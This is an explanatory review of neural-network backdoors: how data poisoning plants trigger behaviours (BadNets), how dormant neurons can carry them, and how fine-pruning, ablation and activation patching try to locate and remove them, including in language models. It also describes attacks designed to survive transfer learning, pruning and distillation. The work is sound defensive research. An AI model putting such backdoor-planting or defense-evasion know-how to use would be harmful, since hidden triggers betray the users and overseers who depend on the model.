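# Dormant neurons and the localization of backdoors, from image classifiers to language models

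## Background: neurons, triggers and what it means to locate a behavior

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. This pattern, called the trigger, might be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in the corner of a picture, or a phrase in a prompt. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network behaves as it should. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign classifier that labels stop signs as speed-limit signs when they have a yellow square on them. To test this outside the dataset, they put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

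Because training a network is expensive, many users pay an outside company to do it or download a network that a stranger has trained. Whoever does the training can add a backdoor.

A defender who suspects a backdoor wants to know where in the network it is located. If a few parts of the network carry it, the defender may be able to remove them without learning what the trigger is. This approach looked promising early on in some image classifiers, because certain neurons fired only when the trigger was present. Whether anything similar holds for language models is harder to settle, partly because saying that a behavior is located somewhere can mean several different things.

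### Neurons and channels

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives, a′, into a new list, a:

a = φ(w a′ + b)

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias (b), and passes the result through a fixed function φ. Training sets the weights and biases. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) call a neuron "active" when its output is above zero and "dormant" when it is zero.

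In the handwritten digit images that Gu and colleagues used, the bottom right corner is always dark, and one of their triggers was a single bright pixel there. A neuron could depend on that pixel alone, with weight 4 and bias −2. When the pixel is dark (brightness 0), the sum is −2 and the ReLU outputs 0, so the neuron is dormant on every clean image. When the trigger makes the pixel bright (brightness 1), the sum and the output are both 2, so the neuron is active on every triggered image.

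Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the layer applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to every patch. The neurons that share a filter form a channel, and their activations map where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The digit classifier of Gu and colleagues has 16 channels in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, and later ones to more complex shapes. The last convolutional layer comes just before the layers that turn these maps into a class label. Liu and colleagues concentrated on this layer because it encodes features sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect than in earlier layers. They use "pruning a neuron" to mean removing a whole channel.

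### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, and gave the copies the labels an attacker would want. They then trained the network as usual on the originals and the copies together. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the network's outputs and the labels, and the network can fit both the originals and the copies only if its output depends on the trigger.

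In one version of the attack, the attacker wanted the network to classify a triggered image of any digit as the next digit up. A network trained without poisoned data misclassified 0.50% of clean images, and the backdoored network misclassified 0.48%. On triggered images, the backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label only 0.56% of the time. Poisoning more of the training data made the backdoor more reliable but somewhat increased errors on clean images. Poisoning 10% of the data was enough for the attack to work.

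These numbers also show why testing on clean data does not reveal a backdoor. A user measures accuracy on held-out images and rejects the network if it is too low. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test covers only the behavior that the attacker took care to preserve. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, since it could be any shape in any place.

Researchers therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network gets right. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted. Suppose the test set has 1,000 clean digit images, 100 of each digit, and the attacker wants every triggered image to be classified as a 7. The network labels 985 images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 98.5%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 images that are not sevens, leaving out real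 sevens because they would count as successes even without a backdoor. The network outputs 7 for 891 of the 900, so the ASR is 99%. If a defense reduces the correct labels to 970 and the successful attacks to 45, clean accuracy falls to 97% and the ASR to 5%, which most defenders would accept.

When the attacker wants wrong answers and does not care which, Liu and colleagues define the ASR as 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs). Their traffic-sign network had a clean accuracy of 85% and an ASR of 99.2%, so it classified fewer than 1% of the stickered signs correctly. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network without a backdoor fell from 90% to 82% accuracy when the sticker was present, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. The formula gives that network an ASR of about 9%, so an ASR of zero is not always the right target.

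### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector of numbers called its embedding. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that starts as the embedding. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its output to it. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

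Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP layer. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token separately. Its neurons are similar to the ones described above, but many recent models use a smoother activation function than a ReLU. Neurons in those models seldom output exactly zero, so "dormant" has to mean "close to zero". After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a score for every possible next token.

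Even when a backdoor's trigger phrase comes early in the prompt, the language model's response begins at the end. In a transformer, only attention heads move information between token positions, so at least one head must pass on information about the trigger, either directly or through tokens in between.

### Ablation and activation patching

Two kinds of experiment connect a part of a network to a behavior. In an ablation, the experimenter runs the network, overwrites the output of one part, and checks whether the behavior survives. Zero ablation writes in zeros, and mean ablation writes in the part's average output over some set of inputs. Either way, the question is whether the behavior needs the part. (Pruning differs in being permanent.)

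Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre run, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation of one part of the model with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that part carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

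For a backdoor, the natural pair is the same prompt with and without the trigger. Copying a part's activation from the triggered run into the clean run tests whether the part is enough to produce the backdoor. Copying in the other direction tests whether the backdoor needs it, as ablation does, but changes only what the trigger changed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not mirror images and that neither result implies the other. (They use "clean" for the run that shows the behavior, which in the backdoor case is the triggered one.)

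### Necessary, sufficient, dedicated

"The backdoor is localized" can mean that a few parts of the network are necessary, so that removing them disables the trigger. It can also mean that a few parts are sufficient, so that activating them without the trigger produces the attacker's behavior. Or it can mean that a few parts are dedicated, in that they do nothing else. To remove the backdoor without damaging ordinary behavior, a defender needs parts that are both necessary and dedicated.

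An invented example shows how these can differ. A network contains neurons P, Q and R, and gives the attacker's answer whenever the score ReLU(P + Q + R − 12) is above zero. P and Q each output 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. R outputs 10 on every input, and many ordinary answers depend on it.

| Run | P | Q | R | Score | Attacker's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | no |
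| Triggered input | 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 | yes |
| Triggered, P set to zero | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | yes |
| Triggered, P and Q set to zero | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | no |
| Triggered, R set to zero | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Clean, P copied from the triggered run | 5 | 0 | 10 | 3 | yes |
| Clean, R copied from the triggered run | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | no |

P is sufficient and dedicated but not necessary, because Q still produces the behavior when P is zeroed. R is necessary but neither sufficient nor dedicated. Only P and Q together have all three properties. Zeroing neurons one at a time would find only R, while patching them one at a time from the triggered run would find P and Q but miss R.

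Redundancy like that of P and Q also occurs in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which take over a task when an experimenter ablates the head that normally performs it. In work they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the ablation's effect, so a single ablation can make an important part look minor.

Replacing R's output with its average, 10, changes nothing, so R is necessary under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports this pattern in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The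 neurons put out nearly the same values whatever the question, and the model depended on that constant signal. A zero ablation that disables a backdoor could likewise be removing a constant signal that many other behaviors rely on.

Yavuz also reports a real case in which neurons were sufficient but not necessary. The models were given two-step riddles, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Patching in 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character usually made the models answer with the intermediate step. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* riddle, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group shifted the model toward the intermediate step, two subsets with no neuron in common could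 each cause the shift, so neither was necessary. These riddles are not backdoors, but the claim that a particular set of 12 neurons carries a backdoor faces the same problem.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when an ablation changes a behavior, this is evidence that the intervention has that effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that the ablated part is *the* mechanism, because other parts might serve equally well.

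### The choice of unit

The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose P, Q and R are neurons in the same MLP layer. If each layer counts as one part, a single part is necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, but it is far from dedicated to it, since it also contains R and thousands of other neurons. If each neuron counts as one part, accounting for the backdoor takes two parts.

The unit can also be a direction, a fixed vector in activation space whose strength represents some feature. Write the three activations as (P, Q, R). The direction that points equally along P and Q has strength zero on clean inputs, and removing it from the triggered activation (5, 5, 10) leaves (0, 0, 10). This direction has all three properties, though no single neuron does. Token position also matters. If P and Q fire only at the trigger phrase, an experimenter who patches only the final token will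 miss them and may instead find the attention head that carried their signal forward.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the choice of unit matters on six ordinary tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. For each task, they ablated the parts that mattered most and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating parts important to other tasks. The difference should be large if the parts are dedicated to one task. With attention heads and whole MLP layers as units, it was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method for ranking parts. With individual MLP neurons, it was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

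The neurons that mattered varied more from example to example than the heads and MLP layers did, although neurons otherwise seem the better unit. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example also mattered in at least half of the task's examples. For heads and MLP layers, the figure was around 80 to 90%. A backdoor with one fixed trigger might well use the same neurons more consistently than arithmetic does, but these experiments did not test that.

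One reason to look beyond individual neurons is that many are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts and influences the model's behavior on each of them. A polysemantic neuron that helps recognize a trigger would also be active on some clean inputs, so a search for dormant neurons would miss it, and removing it would impair the model's other behavior. A direction can combine small contributions from hundreds of such neurons, so a backdoor may be localized to one direction even though it is distributed across many neurons.

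Patching a direction can activate a neuron that the network doesn't normally use, a problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) works out in detail. Suppose neuron D outputs 6 on triggered inputs and 0 on clean ones, but no later part of the network uses its output. Neuron E is zero on both kinds of input, but would produce the attacker's answer if it became active. Now suppose we patch the direction that points equally along D and E from a triggered run into a clean one. The triggered activation (6, 0) has a component of (3, 3) along that direction, so the patch sets both neurons to 3, and E produces the attacker's answer. By the patching test, this direction is sufficient for the backdoor, yet the network never uses E on real triggered inputs. Recording E's activation on unpatched triggered inputs would show that it is a dormant neuron, not a backdoor neuron.

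## Neurons that fire only when the trigger is present

An attacker who could redesign a network might add a second, smaller network that only detects the trigger, and a final layer that substitutes the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. The backdoor would then have its own dedicated parts. Gu and colleagues consider this design but rule it out because the customer usually specifies the architecture and would notice extra layers. Since the attacker can change only the weights, Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether training on poisoned data would produce a similar detector inside the ordinary network.

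### Filters in the digit classifier

In the digit classifier, two convolutional layers feed into two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, the single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The attack that shifts each digit up by one succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. A narrower attack, which relabels one chosen digit as another, worked even better, with an error on triggered images of at most 0.09% across all 90 pairs of digits.

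To see how the network recognized the trigger, Gu and colleagues plotted the filters of the first layer. Each filter is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, so its plot shows roughly which pattern it responds to. The network appeared to have learned dedicated filters for both triggers. (In a shorter workshop version of the study, they count one such filter for the pattern trigger.) They took these filters as a sign that only a few neurons would encode the trigger in deeper layers too.

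However, a filter's weights are not enough to tell whether its channel is dormant on clean images. The network applies the filter to every patch of the image, and a patch that catches the end of a pen stroke may contain one bright pixel on a dark background, much like the patch with the trigger. The channel could then be active on many clean digits, and later layers could recognize the trigger by the activation's position in the image. Gu and colleagues do not report the digit network's activations or test the network with the filters removed.

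### Neurons in the traffic-sign detector

The second network is a Faster R-CNN, a standard design for finding and classifying objects, and it works on photographs taken from a car. Five convolutional layers extract features, a small network proposes regions that may contain a sign, and three fully connected layers label each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign, a warning sign or no sign. The dataset holds 8,612 photographs of American signs. As triggers, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they trained one network to label stop signs with the trigger on them as speed-limit signs, and another to give any sign with the trigger on it a random wrong label.

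The three networks that targeted stop signs labeled between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered ones as speed-limit signs, and their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the honest network's 90.0%. But the network with the bomb trigger got only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs right, against 88.3% for the honest network. With the yellow square and random labels, accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on stickered ones.

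This time the plots showed no filters dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to signs, and therefore stickers, appearing at many sizes and angles. A small first-layer filter can match a bright pixel that is always in the same corner, but not a sticker that is ten pixels wide in one photograph and forty in the next. They suggest that the network might instead detect the trigger gradually, over several layers.

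That is plausible, but they did not test it. Angles probably matter less than sizes, because their poisoning procedure scaled the sticker to fit the sign but did not adjust for the sign's angle. The network also may not have needed a new filter for the yellow square. Most American warning signs are yellow, so filters that respond to yellow would already help a network classify them.

The trigger showed up in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. Gu and colleagues averaged the layer's activations over clean images and over triggered images, then plotted both averages and their difference. Three groups of neurons stood out. According to the paper, these neurons are active if and only if the sticker is present, and the sticker does not affect the other neurons.

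Average activations cannot show that a neuron fires only when the trigger is present. Suppose a neuron outputs 40 on one clean image in a hundred and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.4, which looks like zero on a color scale that runs to 50. The claim that the other neurons are unaffected is also doubtful. In the 2019 journal version of the study by Gu and colleagues, the difference map's scale extends to about −20, so the sticker apparently made some neurons less active, perhaps by covering part of the sign. The workshop version describes the other neurons only as "largely unaffected".

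The versions also differ on what the map compares: one backdoored network on two sets of images in the full paper, but a backdoored network and an honest one in the workshop version. The second comparison would be weaker, since two separately trained networks need not use the same neuron for the same job. The full paper's maps cover only one of the six backdoored networks, the one trained with random wrong labels, although the text describes dedicated neurons in the traffic-sign networks generally.

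### Retraining on Swedish signs

People often adapt a downloaded network to a new task, which is called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five classes. The user keeps the weights of the convolutional layers fixed and trains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. For comparison, Gu and colleagues adapted an American network without the backdoor in the same way.

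| Swedish network adapted from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

The sticker therefore still did harm, but far less than before. The ASR, calculated with Liu and colleagues' formula for untargeted attacks, was 98.5% in the American network and 17.8% in the Swedish one. The harm was also uneven. Accuracy on Swedish warning signs fell by 22.6 points in the backdoored network, but it also fell by 17.3 points in the honest one, so the backdoor did not cause most of the drop.

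A second set of activation maps confirmed that the same neurons fired when a Swedish sign had the sticker. The layers containing these neurons were frozen, so this shows only that the sticker looks similar enough on Swedish and American signs to activate them. Their continued effect on the output is more surprising, because the user had discarded the layers that connected them to wrong labels.

The way training works suggests an explanation. Each training step changes the weight between two neurons in proportion to the output of the first one. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean Swedish image, training never adjusts its outgoing weights, and they keep their random starting values. When a sticker makes the neuron fire, a large signal passes through those random weights and disturbs the answer. On this account the Swedish network never learned a response to the sticker, which would explain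 why the effect is so much weaker than in the American network. (Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would weaken it further.)

All of this depends on the user freezing the layers that detect the sticker. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker backdoored a classifier of German signs by the same poisoning method, and the backdoor gradually disappeared as the user fine-tuned the classifier on a much smaller set of Belgian signs. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which studies backdoors in pretrained vision models, treats partly frozen parameters as a restrictive assumption and fine-tuning the whole model as more realistic.

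Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, go further and argue that transfer learning completely disrupts an ordinary backdoor, because such a backdoor ties the trigger to an output label and the user replaces the output layer. The Swedish result is compatible with most of this, because retraining can destroy the link from the sticker to a particular label while the neurons that detect the sticker survive. Yao and colleagues used this distinction to design a new attack that ties the trigger to features in the layers users are likely to freeze. Of the four defenses they tried, only tuning several layers during transfer worked, though it may reduce accuracy.

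### Amplifying the neurons

Activation maps show only that the neurons fire along with the sticker. To test whether they also affect the output, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor k in the American network, then adapted the result to Swedish signs as before. They tried several values of k. According to the 2019 version, they also multiplied the biases, so a ReLU neuron's output is multiplied by exactly k. The example neuron from the background section, with weight 4 and bias −2, would have weight 80 and bias −40 at k = 20. A dark pixel still gives 0, and a bright one gives 40 instead of 2. If the neurons are silent on clean images, amplifying them should lower accuracy on triggered images and leave clean accuracy unchanged.

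| k | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

At k = 20, accuracy on triggered images was 16.5 points lower than without amplification, but clean accuracy was also 6.6 points lower. The paper's text reports a 3% drop on clean images and a 25% drop on triggered ones, and the abstract repeats the 25%. Neither figure matches the table. Subtracting the 45.1% triggered accuracy at k = 20 from the 70.2% that the honest Swedish network scored on triggered images does give 25 points, but part of that gap existed before amplification.

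Clean accuracy fell at every step, by 15.5 points in all, so some of the amplified neurons were almost certainly active, weakly or rarely, on some clean Swedish signs. A neuron that outputs exactly zero still outputs zero after multiplication by 20, so amplifying truly dormant neurons could not change what the network does on clean images. Training a new network for each k adds some random variation, but that is unlikely to produce such a steady decline. The neurons may have been less active on American signs, but Gu and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of the amplified American networks.

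The widening gap is still good evidence that the amplified neurons respond more to stickered signs than to clean ones, and that their signal reaches the output of the Swedish network. It is less clear how special these neurons are, because amplifying almost any neuron's output 20 times might disrupt a network, and Gu and colleagues did not amplify an equal number of other neurons as a control. They also measured the effect only after retraining, when the original link from the sticker to the wrong labels was gone, so the experiment does not show whether the American network relied on these neurons to misread stickered signs.

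Amplifying a neuron can't show that it is necessary, either. In the invented network from the background section, P and Q can each produce the attacker's answer alone. Multiplying P's output by 20 raises the score on triggered inputs from 8 to 103 and changes nothing on clean ones, yet zeroing P doesn't stop the attack. Likewise, the three groups in the traffic-sign network could have a strong effect when amplified even if other neurons, too weakly active to stand out on a map of averages, carry enough of the trigger's signal to keep the backdoor working without them.

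### Other networks and triggers

Both networks in the study are convolutional, and every trigger is a fixed visual pattern. Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in backdoored face-recognition and speech-recognition networks, which suggests that the result isn't limited to traffic signs, but those networks are also convolutional.

The trigger can also affect which neurons a backdoor uses. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) describes a backdoor that responds only when an image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square. Several neurons must fire together, and the attack gets past a defense that searches for a single neuron able to produce the attacker's label by itself. The attacker's training method matters as well. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), the channels behind conventional backdoors contribute little on clean images, in line with the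 traffic-sign maps. The study also tests a newer attack designed to survive when someone trains a fresh network to imitate the backdoored one on clean images. The channels behind this attack contribute about as much on clean images as ordinary channels do.

Gu and colleagues did not try removing the neurons they had found, but they cautiously suggested that a defender might look for sections of a network that are never active during validation and inspect what those sections do. This search requires only clean images, so the defender would not need to know the trigger.

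## Fine-pruning: removing dormant neurons and then retraining

Gu and colleagues had suggested that a defender look for neurons that clean inputs never activate. In 2018, Liu and colleagues turned this suggestion into a working defense called fine-pruning. They remove the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, then train the rest of the network a little further on clean data. They combine the two steps because each one alone fails against some backdoors that the other can remove.

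### Pruning by average activation

The defender is the user who outsourced the training. She has a validation set of clean inputs that the attacker never had access to. She doesn't know whether there is a trigger, or what it is.

The defender runs the validation set through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. She then removes channels one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measures validation accuracy after each removal. She stops when accuracy falls below a limit she chose in advance. These steps involve no training, so they take little more computation than testing the network several times.

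Engineers already used pruning to reduce the computation networks need, and had found that a network can lose a large share of its neurons without losing accuracy. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that can learn a backdoor and still do its normal job must have had spare neurons. They prune only the last convolutional layer, where removing a channel has a larger effect than in earlier layers.

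A small invented network shows what happens as the pruning goes on. It tells stop signs from speed-limit signs and has four channels, A to D, in its last convolutional layer. It answers "stop" when A + C + D − B is above 2, and "speed limit" otherwise. The trigger is a yellow sticker, which makes B output 10. The validation set has 100 clean images:

| Clean image | Number | A | B | C | D | Score | Answer |
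|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit sign | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | speed limit |
| Speed-limit sign with a yellow frame | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | speed limit |
| Stop sign in full view | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | stop |
| Stop sign partly behind a tree | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | stop |
| Average activation | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.4 | | |

Every answer is right. With the sticker on them, the stop signs get a score of 6 − 10 = −4 or 4 − 10 = −6, so the network calls all 50 of them speed-limit signs. The defender removes channels in the order A, B, C:

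| Channels removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 100% | 0% |
| A, B and C | 90% | 20% |

Removing A changes nothing, because neither kind of input activates it. Removing B disables the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. Removing C makes the network misclassify the ten stop signs behind trees. It misclassifies those ten with or without the sticker, so the 20% in the last row is ordinary error, not a sign that the backdoor has returned. If the defender tolerates a loss of up to 4 points in clean accuracy, she puts C back and stops pruning.

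Liu and colleagues describe the same three phases in real networks, with many channels in each. The defender has no triggered inputs, so she can't measure the ASR or see where one phase ends and the next begins. In the invented network, her accuracy readings are 100%, 100%, 100% and 90%, and she can't tell from them which step removed the backdoor. She therefore has to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops.

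### Pruning three backdoored networks

Liu and colleagues tested the defense on three networks. The first recognizes the faces of 1,283 people, and its backdoor makes it identify anyone wearing a specific pair of sunglasses as one person chosen by the attacker. The second recognizes spoken digits, and adding a noise pattern to the recording makes it output the next digit up. The third is a traffic-sign detector like that of Gu and colleagues, and its backdoor uses a Post-it note as the trigger and random wrong labels. Before any defense, the face and speech networks had clean accuracies of 97.8% and 99%. The speech backdoor was the weakest, with an ASR of 77%.

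Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by about 4 points cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. In all three networks, the attack success rate stayed high until between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels had been removed, then dropped sharply. The last convolutional layers of the speech and traffic-sign networks have 256 channels, so in a layer of that size the drop would come after removing about 174 to 210 channels.

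Most of the removed channels were probably idle, like A in the example, so the late drop doesn't mean that the backdoor occupied most of the layer. There are two possible reasons for the late drop, and the curves look much the same under either. The backdoor channels may be slightly active on clean inputs, as B is, so that they are pruned after the channels that do nothing. There may also be several backdoor channels that can stand in for one another, in which case the attack keeps working until the defender has removed nearly all of them.

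In the background section's terms, pruning shows that the removed channels, taken together, include something necessary for the backdoor and little that the network needs for clean inputs. That is close to what a defender wants, but pruning doesn't show which of the 170 or more channels mattered, or whether activating them without the trigger would produce the attacker's behavior.

Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks immune to the attacks, but that claim is too strong for the traffic-sign network. Under their formula for untargeted attacks, an ASR of 35% and a clean accuracy of about 81% mean that the network still classified only about 53% of stickered signs correctly.

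*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of attacks on training data, summarizes the fine-pruning paper as showing that pruning alone can't remove a backdoor without significantly degrading the network. That is true for an attack designed to resist pruning, but not for the ordinary face and speech backdoors.

### Why clean training should leave a dormant neuron unchanged

A defender with more computing power could skip pruning and fine-tune the network on clean data. Fine-tuning changes the attacker's weights in small steps, so it takes much less computation than training from scratch. Training AlexNet, the design behind the speech network, can take more than six days, while the fine-tuning runs on it finished within an hour. But Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning shouldn't work on a backdoor in dormant neurons.

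Take one ReLU neuron, which turns the sum z = w₁a′₁ + w₂a′₂ + … + b into the output a = ReLU(z). A weight vₖ carries that output to neuron k in the next layer. The loss, L, is a number for the gap between the network's answers and the labels. How far a training step moves a weight depends on the gradient, which is how much L changes per unit change in the weight. Write δₖ for the change in L per unit change in the sum computed by neuron k. Then, for one example:

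∂L/∂vₖ = δₖ · a

∂L/∂wⱼ = (δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + …) · H(z) · a′ⱼ

∂L/∂b = (δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + …) · H(z)

H(z) is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when z is above zero and 0 when z is below zero. If the neuron is dormant on this example, z is below zero, so a and H(z) are both 0 and all three gradients are zero. If it is dormant on every example in the fine-tuning set, the total gradient is zero, and gradient descent never changes the neuron's incoming weights, bias or outgoing weights. The neurons in a convolutional channel share their weights, so this holds for them only if the channel is dormant on every patch of every clean image.

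The one-pixel detector from the background section has weight 4 and bias −2. Suppose it has a single outgoing weight of 3 and δ is 0.5. On a clean digit the pixel is dark, z is −2, and every gradient is zero. The defender has no triggered images, but if they had one with its correct label, the pixel would be bright, z and a would both be 2, and the gradients would be 1 for the outgoing weight and 1.5 for the incoming weight and the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on that image would change the outgoing weight to 2.9, the incoming weight to 3.85 and the bias to −2.15. The detector's contribution to the next layer would fall from 6 to about 4.9, and a few more such steps would weaken it further.

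*Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by writing the update to a weight as a sum over all the paths through the network that include that weight. A path contributes only if every neuron along it is active, so the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron that is silent on all the data get no update. *BAN* (2024), a later defense, uses the same idea to explain that ordinary fine-tuning often fails because clean data does not activate the backdoor.

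### What the argument leaves out

The derivation covers only the part of the update that comes from the loss. Weight decay also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) point out in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* that this affects rarely active filters most, because they get few updates from the loss to offset the shrinking.

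The effect of this shrinkage depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999, they fall to about 90% of their starting values after 1,000 steps. The detector's contribution falls to about 82%, because it depends on weights on both sides of the detector. Reducing that contribution to a tenth of its starting value takes about 11,500 steps. The effect also depends on the training algorithm. Mehta and colleagues trained a small image classifier with L2 regularization, a related penalty on large weights. At one common strength, 71% of the filters ended up inactive with the Adam optimizer and none did with plain gradient descent. They found that Adam combined with this penalty shrinks weights especially fast when the loss gradient is small. A defender who fine-tunes this way might therefore weaken a dormant backdoor neuron without ever activating it.

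In *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input to a standard range across a batch of examples. A filter that stops activating in these networks tends to stay inactive, and weight decay then pushes its parameters toward zero. Noticeable numbers of collapsed filters appeared only when they retrained an already trained network, as in fine-tuning.

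Other additions to training can change a silent neuron more directly. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, add a penalty that keeps the weight vectors in a layer at roughly unit length and at right angles to one another. When the active neurons' weights change, the penalty changes the dead neurons' weights too, and some dead neurons start firing again. Rosseau et al. also note that jointly normalizing a layer's inputs can carry gradient from active neurons to dead ones.

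Real backdoor neurons may also be only nearly dormant. In the invented network, B is active on the yellow-framed speed-limit sign, so that image produces a nonzero gradient for B's weights. The gradient for an outgoing weight is δ · a, so it is small when the activation is small, but the updates can add up over many steps. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, define an inactive neuron as one that outputs zero on the entire training set, but in practice they count any neuron whose output stays below a small threshold such as 0.01. A neuron that stays below the threshold on a defender's few hundred validation images might exceed it on a larger set.

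The argument also applies only to the neuron's own weights, and fine-tuning can alter the neuron's inputs by changing earlier layers. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues note that a dead neuron can revive if the boundary between its active and inactive regions shifts, although few of the dead filters in their image classifier revived.

The other neurons in its layer can change as well. Suppose clean training raises the weight of channel D in the invented network from 1 to 2.5, which is plausible because training often keeps raising the scores of answers that are already right. On a stickered stop sign in full view, the score becomes 15 − 10 = 5, and the network answers "stop". Only the ten signs behind trees, whose score is still −6, keep the attacker's label. The ASR falls from 100% to 20%, although B's weights have not changed.

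### Fine-tuning alone

If this argument were complete, fine-tuning without pruning would have almost no effect on an ordinary backdoor. Liu and colleagues found this on only one of their three networks, the traffic-sign network, where the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 92.1%. On speech it fell from 77% to 43.5%, a large drop that still leaves a usable attack. On faces it fell from 100% to 0%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 97.8%.

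They write that fine-tuning "does not always work" and explain why it fails, but its success on the face network also needs an explanation. Pruning also reduced that network's ASR to zero, so its backdoor depended on channels with low clean activation. Either those channels were active often enough on clean faces for fine-tuning to change them, or the rest of the network changed in a way that outweighed them, as D does in the example. Comparing the channels' weights before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations.

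Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on a different network in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They backdoored a classifier of small photographs with a trigger that blends a fixed picture into the whole image, then fine-tuned it for 100 passes over a clean set 5% the size of the original training data. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and the weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer hardly changed in size.

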